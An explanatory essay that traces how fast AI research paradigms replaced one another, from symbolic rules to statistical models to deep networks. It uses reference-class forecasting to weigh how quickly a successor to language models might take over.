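# How fast machine-learning paradigms have displaced one another, and what that says about the next displacement

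## What counts as one paradigm displacing another?

Researchers in artificial intelligence have changed their main methods several times since a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956. Early programs followed rules that people had written. Later programs learned from data, first through statistics and then, in the 2010s, through large neural networks. Most work on language now uses a kind of neural network called the transformer. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are transformers trained to predict text.

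Forecasters look at these changes to estimate how soon a better kind of AI than the language model would take over if one appeared. The estimate matters to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, to come from learning algorithms like those of the human brain. If new methods usually need decades to win and spread, language models have a long head start on brain-like AGI, but if a few years are enough, brain-like AGI could still come first.

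Published guesses differ widely. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a new paradigm could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), counts five years from the invention of the transformer to ChatGPT. These periods start and end at different stages, so comparing them requires first deciding which stages to measure between.

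### How each method would catch spam

Deciding whether an email is spam is a small task that every one of these methods can do.

A symbolic program applies rules that a person wrote. One rule might label a message as spam if it contains "you have won" and the sender is not in the address book. When spammers switch to "y0u have w0n", somebody has to write another rule. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) describes the symbolic approach as one in which people design both the expressions that represent knowledge and the rules of inference applied to them.

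A statistical program estimates its behaviour from examples, but a person still has to choose what it counts, such as the words in an email. Suppose "prize" occurs in 4 percent of spam and 0.1 percent of wanted mail. Seeing that word multiplies the odds of spam by 40. If "meeting" occurs in 0.5 percent of spam and 5 percent of wanted mail, seeing it divides the odds by 10. When half of all mail is spam, a message with both words has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of being spam. The calculation works surprisingly well, even though it treats the words as independent and they aren't.

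Kernel methods are a branch of the statistical family. They compare the new message with labelled old ones through a fixed similarity function K, for instance the number of words that two messages share. The program computes

score(x) = Σ aᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where x is the new message, xᵢ an old one, and yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for wanted mail. Training sets the weights aᵢ and the constant b, and a positive score means spam. The best-known kernel method, the support vector machine (SVM), chooses the weights so that the boundary between the two kinds of mail has the widest possible margin. Only messages near the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, end up with a weight above zero.

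A deep network learns its similarity function instead of using a fixed one. The message enters as numbers and passes through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the errors on labelled mail, and training adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Early layers may come to respond to fragments of words, and later ones to something like an urgent request for money, although nobody specifies these features.

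Recurrent networks and transformers are both deep networks, but they process sequences differently. A recurrent network reads an email one word at a time, computing its new memory at each step from the old memory and the current word. A clue in the first line has to survive hundreds of updates before the network classifies the email. The best-known version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has gates that help preserve it. The steps still have to run in order, so the network can't make full use of hardware built to do many things at once.

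A transformer relates all the words in a message to one another directly, through an operation called attention. For each word, it computes a relevance score for every word in the message, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the other words in those proportions. Attention links the name of a bank in the first line to a suspicious web address in the last in a single step, and all positions can be processed in parallel. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so a thousand words make a million pairs. Hybrids, which mix attention layers with layers of another kind, are mostly attempts to reduce that computation.

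### Large and small changes of paradigm

The word "paradigm" in this sense comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book on scientific revolutions. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the term to AI and summarises a paradigm as a set of theories and methods that a community accepts as a guide to inquiry. In Kuhn's account, scientists mostly do "normal science", filling in the details, until the problems that the paradigm handles badly build into a crisis and a rival replaces it. Dhar identifies symbolic AI's crisis as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the practical difficulty of getting experts' knowledge into a program.

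Working researchers use the word "paradigm" far more freely. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Many described "paradigm shifts" every few years, and several counted prompting, which means steering a finished model with written instructions, as one. Under a definition this broad, paradigms appear to displace one another quickly.

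For dating displacements, it is enough to define a paradigm as a family of methods that most researchers on a task build on and compare their own work against. The dominant paradigm is the incumbent, and the one that may replace it is the challenger. Displacement has happened when the challenger is the majority approach on the task and the incumbent has fallen to a small minority. Rival machine-learning paradigms can be compared on a common test, which Kuhn doubted was possible for rival paradigms in science. For example, anyone can run a rule-based filter and a transformer on the same thousand emails and count the mistakes.

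The definition covers changes of very different sizes. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recognises three foundational paradigms: symbolic AI, classical statistical learning and deep learning. On that count, the move from recurrent networks to transformers took place inside a single paradigm. A team that switched could keep its training data, training algorithm, most of its software and all of its staff. The move from symbolic to statistical methods changed what researchers needed to know. They no longer needed a linguist to write good rules for a language, but they did need data and some statistics to estimate probabilities. One person Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described peers from linguistics departments who left because the focus on machine learning alienated them.

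Alexander pictures the advances as a family tree, with neural networks near the root in the 1950s, modern deep learning at 2010 and the transformer at 2017. He asks how far back the common ancestor of language models and AGI lies, and thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. Byrnes expects a learning algorithm so unlike today's that the known relations between computing power and performance would no longer apply. The two writers would therefore look for a precedent in different parts of the record, though both think a new paradigm could come soon.

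### The outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives a reason to consult past cases when forecasting. It distinguishes singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, while the usual sales of novels of that type are distributional. People rely on the first kind and neglect the second, even when they have little of the first. This makes their plans too optimistic, partly because they underestimate how small risks add up. If ten things could each delay a project, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one will happen is 65 percent.

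Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually last before asking what might go wrong with this one. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into reference class forecasting, a procedure for large building projects. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it.

Flyvbjerg illustrates the procedure with a story from Kahneman. A team in Israel was writing a school curriculum, and its members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

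The 40 percent matter as much as the seven to ten years. A forecaster who counts only the AI transitions that happened leaves out every failed challenger that people expected to win, and will be too confident that the next transition will happen at all.

Details of the present case come in afterwards, and Kahneman and Tversky wanted them to count only as far as such details have predicted outcomes before. In simplified form:

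forecast = class average + r × (first impression − class average)

Here r runs from 0, where impressions predict nothing, to 1, where they predict perfectly. If novels of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor's enthusiasm suggests 20,000, and r is 0.25, the forecast is 8,000.

Choosing the reference class is hard. A broad class, such as "every change of method in AI", supplies more cases but mixes unlike things. A narrow class, such as "changes of architecture within deep learning", may hold too few cases to show the real spread of outcomes, and this one fits a brain-like successor only if that successor is a modest change. Kahneman and Tversky also allowed that some questions are close to unique, such as when someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia. The date of AGI looks similar. They suggested that a forecaster can sometimes get round the problem by changing the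 quantity. For example, development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by percentage of cost overrun. The number of years between a new method's first clear victory and its general adoption can likewise be compared across paradigms, since it means roughly the same thing for an SVM and a transformer.

Flyvbjerg reports good evidence that the outside view improves forecasts of ordinary projects, but he acknowledges that it may miss unprecedented outcomes and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Both problems might affect forecasts of a successor to language models.

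### Four dates and two durations

Timing a displacement requires four dates. The first is the year of the challenger's first working form. The second is the date of the decisive win, the first public result in which the challenger beats the best incumbent by a margin the field accepts. The third is the year the challenger becomes the majority approach on the task, and the fourth is the year the incumbent becomes marginal. The preparation lag runs from the first working form to the decisive win, and the takeover time runs from the decisive win to majority use. Neither measure uses the fourth date, but a displacement is only partial until the incumbent becomes marginal.

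The first date is the hardest to settle. For deep networks, the decisive win is usually dated to 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, so the length of the preparation lag depends almost entirely on which first date one chooses.

| Starting point | Year | Years to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, a network with one trainable layer | 1958 | 54 |
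| Multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 45 |
| Publication of the differentiation method behind backpropagation | 1970 | 42 |
| Network trained by backpropagation recognises handwritten postcode digits | 1989 | 23 |
| New training methods revive interest in many-layered networks | 2006 | 6 |

None of these starting points is absurd. Writers who think new paradigms are slow will start in 1967 or 1970 and report a lag of four decades, while those who think they are fast will start in 2006 and report a few years. A reasonable rule is to start with the earliest system that did a real task, however modestly, and learned by essentially the method that later won. That rule gives a starting date of 1989 and a lag of 23 years, though someone who puts more weight on the number of layers could fairly object. The choice doesn't affect the takeover time, which is measured from 2012.

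The rule also works only in hindsight. The first working form of whatever follows language models may already exist in a little-read paper, in which case its preparation lag began years ago.

Byrnes's forecast of zero to two years starts when the new paradigm is clearly relevant to AGI, for example because people are using it widely for intellectual work, and ends at superintelligence. He says that reaching the starting point takes most of the effort, so his forecast is compatible with decades of preparation. He expects superintelligence before anyone has put the new systems into general use, so the period may end before a paradigm takeover in the historical sense has begun. The record of past takeovers therefore cannot directly confirm or refute his forecast.

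### Three measures of who is ahead

The decisive win normally comes on a benchmark, a shared test with published scores. Benchmarks give precise dates, but one team can take the lead while everyone else carries on as before. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that shared benchmarks became central to language research only in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Before that, people judged demonstrations by eye, so there is often no score to show when a statistical system first beat a symbolic one. Benchmarks can also be poor substitutes for real work, and one interviewee from industry said that "most of the academic benchmarks out there are not real tasks".

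The share of new papers is the natural measure for the majority date because it reflects what researchers as a group are doing, but the result depends on what one counts. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) searched 7,650 papers from ten language-processing conferences for the term "language model" and its common abbreviations. The share of papers with at least one mention rose from 35 percent in mid-2020 to 84 percent at the end of 2023. But this method counts a paper that mentions language models only to criticise them the same as one that builds them. It would also miss a new paradigm that kept the old one's name, and the models that researchers meant by the term did change over the same period.

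Very broad counts have a different weakness, in that they don't show which kind of machine learning is gaining ground. For *SciEvo*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2024) extracted keywords from two million papers across the sciences. Before 2010, an average of 0.31 of each year's top 20 keywords concerned machine learning, and from 2015 the average was 9.5. This increase shows only that machine learning as a whole grew relative to physics and mathematics.

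Growth in a field also distorts the share of researchers using each method. According to Gururaja and colleagues, the number of people publishing at the main language-processing venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. If all 715 had kept their old methods and every newcomer had taken up new ones, the old methods would have fallen to 4 percent of researchers even though nobody had switched. In a field that doubles every few years, a new method can therefore take over quickly more because newcomers adopt it than because existing researchers switch to it. Fashion adds to this effect. The same interviewees described how a key paper sets off a wave of easy follow-up work that applies the new method to every available task.

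The third measure, deployed systems, is closest to what most people mean by taking over, but it is the hardest to apply because companies seldom publish what they run. Even well-known cases are arguable. Alexander gets a lag of five years by treating ChatGPT as the first commercially successful product built on a transformer, but Google was already using BERT, a transformer, in its search engine in 2019, which would make the lag two years. Old methods can also stay in use long after researchers lose interest in them. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter, still scores mail with a large set of hand-written rules, alongside a classifier that counts words.

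## How long did statistical methods take to overtake symbolic ones?

Between the 1980s and the 2000s, statistical methods displaced hand-written rules in one language task after another. Rules had beaten learning in the 1960s, when symbolic AI displaced the perceptron, the one-layer neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had presented in 1958. It's still disputed whether symbolic AI was the better method.

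### The perceptron controversy

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and answers yes if the total is above zero. After a wrong answer, a simple rule shifts the weights towards the correct answer. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of symbolic AI at MIT, worked out the limits of such devices in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Church (2011) explains in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that a perceptron can learn a distinction only if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, separates the yes cases from the no cases.

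"Exclusive or" is the standard example of a distinction it can't learn. The perceptron should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, which requires four things of its weights:

- first input only: w₁ + b > 0
- second input only: w₂ + b > 0
- neither: b ≤ 0
- both: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the first two lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b ≤ 0, it follows that w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, which contradicts the last line. A network with a second layer can compute exclusive or, but in 1969 nobody had a good procedure for training one.

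Many people later took the book *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were a dead end. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran calls this the official interpretation in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He argues that researchers could reasonably have read the evidence in several ways, and that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI had become an established institution with its own funding and authority.

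His doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), goes further and treats technical superiority as the result of closing a controversy, and therefore never as the cause. This seems too strong, because the four inequalities contradict one another no matter who funds the research. But they apply to a single layer. Nobody yet knew whether several layers could be trained, so researchers had to rely on judgement, which reputation and money could strongly influence.

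The main research groups did not all stop working on neural networks for the same reason (Olazaran, 1993, *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*). Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford couldn't train multi-layer networks and moved to adaptive filters, which clean up signals on telephone lines. The group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to a robot that planned its actions with symbolic methods. Rosenblatt carried on until his death in 1971.

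The evidence on funding is more second-hand. *The Perceptron's Fall*, a chapter of KubeDojo's online course, reports that Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, which supported Rosenblatt. Denicoff described a large gap between that support and what ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave symbolic AI. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site, Papert admits he was hardly neutral and compares the usual history to a fairy tale in which he has a part.

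Citation counts suggest that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book came too late to have caused the displacement of neural networks. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) used search terms to collect 65,522 publications on symbolic AI and 106,278 on "connectionist" AI, meaning neural networks, and compared how many from each collection other researchers cited over time. Symbolic work gradually took the lead from the early 1960s. Minsky and Papert's arguments circulated before the book appeared, but the book more likely helped to keep neural networks out of favour than pushed them out.

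By the late 1960s, symbolic programs could solve algebra problems stated in simple English, which was far beyond any perceptron, while perceptrons were better suited to recognising patterns. The two camps seldom attempted the same task, so no decisive win marks when one overtook the other. It is easier to measure how long the rejection of neural networks lasted. Olazaran dates the closing of the controversy over perceptrons to the late 1960s and its reopening to the late 1980s, so the field neglected neural networks for about twenty years, partly because of a conclusion that Minsky and Papert's proofs didn't support.

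### Speech recognition

Speech recognition was the first language task in which statistical methods overtook symbolic ones. In the 1970s, as Brill and Mooney recount, most speech researchers tried to put knowledge about language into their programs. An expert might write one rule that "did you" can sound like "didja", then another rule for the next such case.

James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM took a different approach in the mid-1970s. They used hidden Markov models, which treat a word as a chain of hidden states, roughly one for each part of each sound. The model contains the probability of moving from one state to the next and the probability that each state produces a given stretch of audio. To transcribe a recording A, the program looks for the word sequence W that maximises

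P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words explain the audio. The second, the language model, measures how common the word sequence is, based on counts from a large amount of text. If a recording fits "a bowl of ice cream" and "a bowl of I scream" equally well, the language model gives "a bowl of ice cream" the higher score because that sequence is more common.

Training starts from rough guesses. The program estimates which stretch of audio belongs to which state, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. If speakers often say "didja", the probabilities will reflect it without anyone writing a rule. More recordings usually improve the estimates, while someone adding a rule to a large set has to check whether it conflicts with the others.

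Brill and Mooney report that IBM's models outperformed the knowledge-based systems during the 1980s, but they don't identify any one contest that settled the matter. Laboratories had mostly tested their systems on their own recordings, which made the results hard to compare. That changed when Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA (formerly ARPA), restarted funding in the mid-1980s with an emphasis on evaluation. Church thinks no other kind of programme could have got funding in America at the time (*A Survey of 25 Years of Evaluation*, 2019).

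In DARPA's common evaluations, every team received the same training recordings, and a government laboratory counted errors on new ones. From 1987 the teams worked on naval queries with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. In 1988 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, built on hidden Markov models, could recognise continuous speech from people whose voices were not in its training data. By about 1990 most of the competing systems used hidden Markov models. Statistical methods therefore won decisively some time between 1983, when IBM's group published a full account of its method, and 1988.

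### Translation

Peter Brown and others in the same IBM group then applied the idea to translation. Commercial systems such as Systran relied on large bilingual dictionaries and on rules for grammar and word order. Brown and his colleagues instead used the speech formula, with a French sentence F in place of the audio. They treated F as a garbled version of an English sentence and looked for the English sentence E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E).

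They estimated the first factor from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. The text shows which sentences correspond, but not which words. Suppose it contained only two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". The program starts by dividing each French word's count evenly among the English words in its pair. Because "la" occurs with "the" twice, the first round of counting gives it a 50 percent probability as the translation of "the", against 25 percent each for "maison" and "fleur".

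The program then counts again using these probabilities. "Maison" is now twice as likely to come from "house" as from "the", so "house" gets two-thirds of the credit for it. "The" gets only the remaining third, so the probability that it translates as "la" rises to 60 percent. Further rounds sharpen these probabilities and produce a bilingual dictionary without anyone writing the entries.

Brown's group outlined the method in 1988. In 1990 it reported a trial on 73 short French sentences and judged about half of the translations acceptable. By 1993 its system, Candide, was competing with Systran in DARPA's tests. Candide's English read more fluently, but Systran conveyed more of the meaning. Yorick Wilks, a prominent symbolic researcher, accepted that results should decide. He wrote that anyone working on machine translation must care about success, and he called the published debate between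 rationalism and empiricism silly (Wilks, 1994).

The 1993 results produced no clear winner. Brown and other leading members of the group left IBM around that time, and few outsiders had the software or computers to continue the work. Researchers at a 1999 workshop rebuilt the main tools and released them publicly. In the following years, systems that translated short phrases instead of single words performed much better. Google's statistical system came first in the US government's public tests in 2005, far ahead of Systran's rule-based system. The automatic score measured overlap with human translations and tended to undervalue rule-based systems, but the gap was so large that this bias probably doesn't explain all of it.

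Google used Systran for most languages on its public translation site until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system. Moses, a free statistical toolkit, appeared the same year. The post *can be aptly compared with challenges*, published in mid-2008 on a researcher's blog, Earning My Turns, described statistical translation as arguably the most rapidly improving area of language processing. Neural translation displaced statistical translation within a decade.

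### Parsing

A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A hand-written grammar typically allows too many structures. In "she ate the pizza with a fork", the phrase "with a fork" may describe the eating or the pizza, and both readings are grammatical. A long newspaper sentence can have thousands of readings.

Statistical parsers rank the readings. In the simplest version, the probability of a structure is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it:

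P(tree) = P(rule 1) × P(rule 2) × … × P(rule n)

The parser estimates each rule's probability by counting how often the rule occurs in sentences that people have analysed. Better parsers also count combinations of words, so they can learn that "with a fork" usually modifies "ate" and "with olives" usually modifies "pizza".

The counts came from treebanks, collections of sentences with their structures marked. Researchers at Lancaster University built an early probabilistic parser on a small treebank in the mid-1980s. The Penn Treebank, which the University of Pennsylvania released in the early 1990s, was much larger and included about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Producing it still took years of skilled labour by people who knew grammar, but they had to decide only what one sentence meant at a time, rather than write rules that held for every sentence.

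In 1995 David Magerman's statistical parser beat an IBM parser built around a hand-written grammar on sentences from computer manuals. On newspaper text, it found about 85 percent of the phrases in sentences of up to 40 words. Parsers by Michael Collins and Eugene Charniak raised that figure to about 90 percent by 2000. Researchers adopted statistical methods quickly. A summary in the *Special Issue on Empirical Natural Language Processing* (1997) lists parsing, tagging words by part of speech, and dividing up text as the areas where most empirical work had taken place. Empirical work on meaning was only beginning.

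### Counting papers and people

The ACL Anthology, a public archive of papers on computational linguistics, makes it possible to look for the same change across the whole field. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, analysed about 12,500 papers from it and traced trends from 1978 to 2006. Their algorithm grouped words that tend to occur together into 100 topics and estimated how much of each paper belonged to each topic. The share of topic z in year y is the average over that year's C papers:

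share(z, y) = (1/C) Σ P(z | d)

where d runs over the papers. If three papers were 60, 30 and 0 percent about probabilistic models, the topic's share for the year would be 30 percent.

Probabilistic models began to rise in 1988. Of the ten papers from that year that most strongly represented the new topics, six were about speech or had authors who had published on it, and only one appeared at the ACL's annual conference. *Machine Learning in Speech and Language Technologies* (Fung and Roth, 2005) also credits success in speech for the spread of statistical methods to text.

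Hall and colleagues also found a shift from "classical" to statistical translation and a steep fall in work on meaning between 1978 and 2001. They plotted each topic's yearly share as a smoothed curve, mostly on scales that stop at 20 percent, and printed no values. A topic's share also doesn't measure how many papers used a method. The probabilistic topic includes ordinary words such as "table" and "figure", and one of the papers most typical of the related classification topic is Eric Brill's "A Simple Rule-Based Part of Speech Tagger", in which a program learned the rules from data.

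The archive's coverage changes too. Speech papers surge from 1989 to 1994 because the archive includes papers from DARPA's speech and language workshops, which were held in those years. The workshops probably also account for some of the early rise in statistical methods.

Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, followed people through much the same material, about 13,000 papers by 11,000 authors, excluding those from before 1980. They assigned each paper to every topic that made up at least a tenth of it, then counted how many people published in each pair of topics each year. Grouping years with similar patterns gave four periods: 1980–1988, 1989–1994, 1995–2001 and 2002–2008. The second coincided with government evaluations of speech and text systems. The third was a time of flux, when no year closely resembled another. By the fourth, researchers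 on many topics shared statistical methods.

Newcomers did much to bring about the change. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989, 25 worked on speech recognition. Sixteen of them stopped publishing there after the evaluations ended, while the other nine stayed, mostly by moving to language topics. Anderson and colleagues conclude that government funding caused the influx and helped the field move to modern methods. The timing fits, but they had no similar field without such funding for comparison.

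Neither study measures the share of papers that used statistics, but Robert Moore and Frederick Jelinek each did so for the ACL's meetings. Church plots their results, which show a steep rise. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, write that there were very few statistical papers at ACL conferences in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later. Statistical papers must have become the majority in between, probably in the mid or late 1990s. Cardie and Mooney (1999), introducing a *Special Issue on Natural Language Learning*, noted that most of this fast-growing work was still coming from outside the machine-learning community.

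Displaced methods often keep appearing in papers. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced named algorithms through ACL conference papers from 1979 to 2020. An algorithm in decline typically lost its central place before the number of papers mentioning it alongside others fell.

The citation curves of Cardon and colleagues cross again in the mid-1990s, this time in favour of neural networks. This crossing does not date the statistical takeover, because the curves mostly leave out the methods that were winning in language. Cardon and colleagues searched for terms such as "perceptron" and "backprop" on one side and "expert system" and "Prolog" on the other, and neither list includes hidden Markov models or treebank parsers. The second crossing may owe much to engineers in other fields who used small neural networks, and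 to the decline of expert systems.

### Did the collapse of expert systems cause the change?

Expert systems were symbolic programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from specialists. Companies used them in the 1980s for jobs such as checking that a computer order included all the necessary parts. Many ran on costly machines built for the programming language Lisp.

Church reproduces a timeline from Wikipedia in which the market for Lisp machines collapses in 1987, the US government cancels new spending on AI under its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1988, and expert systems reach their low point around 1993. Japan's Fifth Generation project faded in the same period, though Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as rules, continued. Church argues that the shortage of money made language researchers receptive to an approach that promised reliable results. He took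 part in the statistical revival, so he saw the change of mood firsthand but is not a neutral source.

The collapse cannot have been the original cause of the rise of statistical methods, because Baker and Jelinek had working systems more than ten years before it, and Wayne was already funding evaluations in the mid-1980s. The papers that mark the start of the rise in 1988 reported work that must have begun earlier. The collapse could still have sped up adoption in the early 1990s, when younger researchers were choosing methods and agencies wanted measurable progress.

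The two declines also shared a cause, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, which made expert systems expensive to update and hand-written grammars hard to extend. But companies that gave up expert systems mostly went back to ordinary software rather than adopting statistical models, so the commercial collapse was not a displacement.

### Preparation lags and takeover times

The starting dates below follow the rule that gave 1989 for deep networks, and the majority dates refer to researchers on the task.

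| Field | First working form | Decisive win | Majority | Preparation lag | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1975 | 1983–1988 | about 1990 | 8–13 years | 2–7 years |
| Translation | 1988–1990 | about 2005 | 2003–2007 | 15–17 years | 0–2 years |
| Parsing | 1985–1988 | 1995 | 1997–2000 | 7–10 years | 2–5 years |

The majority dates are estimates from evaluations, special issues and researchers' recollections, and each could be wrong by two or three years. Translation is the least certain case. Most researchers on the task may already have been using statistics before Google's result in 2005, so the takeover time could be zero. Counting Candide's greater fluency in 1993 as the decisive win would instead give a lag of three to five years and a takeover time of ten to fourteen years.

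The time from first working form to majority use depends less on such choices, since it doesn't require a date for when statistical methods beat symbolic ones. It was about 15 years for speech, 13 to 19 for translation and 9 to 15 for parsing. The three figures are not independent, because IBM's speech researchers also started statistical translation, and the later fields could borrow methods that speech researchers had spent years developing.

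## How long did deep networks take to overtake kernel methods?

Neural networks had recovered from the perceptron controversy by the late 1980s, and many researchers used them until the support vector machine (SVM), a kernel method, displaced them in the second half of the 1990s. The success of deep networks in the 2010s was therefore a comeback, and several of the people who led it had been working on neural networks all along.

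### How SVMs pushed neural networks aside

Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik published the modern form of the SVM in 1992, and according to *Support Feature Machines* (2019) it quickly became the most popular classification method. If one straight line separates two groups of examples, so do many others. The perceptron stops at the first one it finds, while the SVM chooses the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples on either side. A new example that differs slightly from the old ones will then probably still fall on the correct side.

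In symbols, the boundary is w·x + b = 0, where w holds the weights. If w and b are scaled so that the nearest examples on the two sides score +1 and −1, the margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Training then means solving

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

For example, if w = (3, 4), then ‖w‖ is 5 and the margin is 0.4 wide. When the two groups overlap, the program allows some examples on the wrong side and adds a penalty for each.

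A straight boundary can't solve exclusive or, but the kernel trick offers a cheap way round that limit. Take two inputs and the similarity function

K(x, z) = (1 + x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)²

Multiplying out the square gives the same number as turning each example into six features, (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂), multiplying matching features and adding the products. *Support Vector Machines with Applications* illustrates kernels with a similar mapping from two dimensions to six. If one example has both inputs on and the other has only the first on, the short formula gives (1 + 1)² = 4, and the six features give 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4.

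The sixth feature contains the product x₁x₂, which the perceptron lacked. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½ equals ½ when exactly one input is on and −½ otherwise, so a flat boundary in the space of the six features can compute exclusive or.

The saving grows with the number of inputs. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 306,936 pairs of different pixels, but the kernel needs only 784 multiplications, a sum and a square. *Supervised Classification* (2017) traces the trick back to the 1960s and gives the Gaussian kernel, which corresponds to infinitely many features, as an extreme example.

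Researchers also liked SVMs because training one is a convex problem, meaning that the function to minimise is shaped like a single bowl. Any method that keeps going downhill reaches the bottom, so two laboratories with the same data and settings get the same boundary. A neural network's error has many valleys, and the result of training depended on random starting weights and on settings that people learned to choose by experience. The SVM guarantee covers only the search for weights, though. *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) points out that choosing the kernel still takes prior knowledge of the data.

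In 1995 Vapnik bet his Bell Labs colleague Larry Jackel a dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks like those of the time. He lost, but for most of those ten years the field moved towards his view. Neural networks lost favour even at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS, now NeurIPS), which had grown up around them. In 2000 its organisers observed that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "SVMs" in the title were more likely to be. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) report this in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, where they defend neural networks, although Platt had invented a widely used method of training SVMs.

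Results on MNIST, a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, suggest that SVMs were no more accurate than neural networks, at least on images. MNIST has 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. When researchers enlarged the training set with simple distortions, such as shifted copies, the best SVM and a small convolutional network both had an error rate of 0.6 percent, or 60 mistakes. The network's error rate fell to 0.4 percent, or 40 mistakes, with more elaborate distortions that imitated the wobble of a writer's hand. That improvement owes as much to the extra data as to the network.

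Most tasks in the 1990s had far fewer examples than MNIST, and on those tasks SVMs were hard to beat and much easier to get right. SVMs took about eight years after the 1992 paper to gain favour at NIPS, with no decisive win that can be dated.

### The 23 years before AlexNet

Paul Werbos proposed training neural networks with backpropagation in his 1974 thesis, but few people noticed the idea until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way could learn useful features in their middle layers.

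Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs applied the method to postcode digits in 1989, using a convolutional network. Such a network slides a small grid of weights, typically 5 by 5, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a network that has learned to detect a stroke in one part of the image can detect it in any other. The group's network had about 10,000 weights. After three days of training on 7,291 digits, it misread 5 percent of 2,007 new ones.

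By 1998 LeCun and his colleagues had built a larger version, LeNet-5, and described a commercial system that read several million bank cheques a day. Neural networks were in heavy commercial use just as researchers were abandoning them. Simard and colleagues blame the neglect of convolutional networks on how hard they were to program, and write that people thought good results required "arcane black magic".

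A more basic problem was that the error signal could fade before it reached the early layers of a deep network. Backpropagation multiplies the signal at each layer, and the S-shaped function in common use contributed a factor of at most 0.25. Unless the weights make up for it, ten layers shrink the signal to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth of its original size, and the early layers learn almost nothing.

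In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got round this by training one layer at a time. Each layer first learned, without labels, to model the patterns in the output of the layer below. Backpropagation then adjusted the whole stack from a good starting point. With no built-in knowledge that the inputs formed an image, their network had an error rate of 1.25 percent on MNIST, against 1.4 percent for an SVM. The gain was small, but it persuaded more researchers that depth could help. *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures*, for example, tested the new training procedures on tasks designed to be harder than plain digits. It groups kernel SVMs with one-hidden-layer networks as "shallow" models.

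Faster computers made layer-by-layer training unnecessary. In 2009 a Stanford group trained networks on graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once, and reported speeds up to 70 times those of an ordinary processor. A year later Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland used a graphics processor to train a deep network with plain backpropagation and reached an error rate of 0.35 percent on MNIST. Their convolutional networks won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011.

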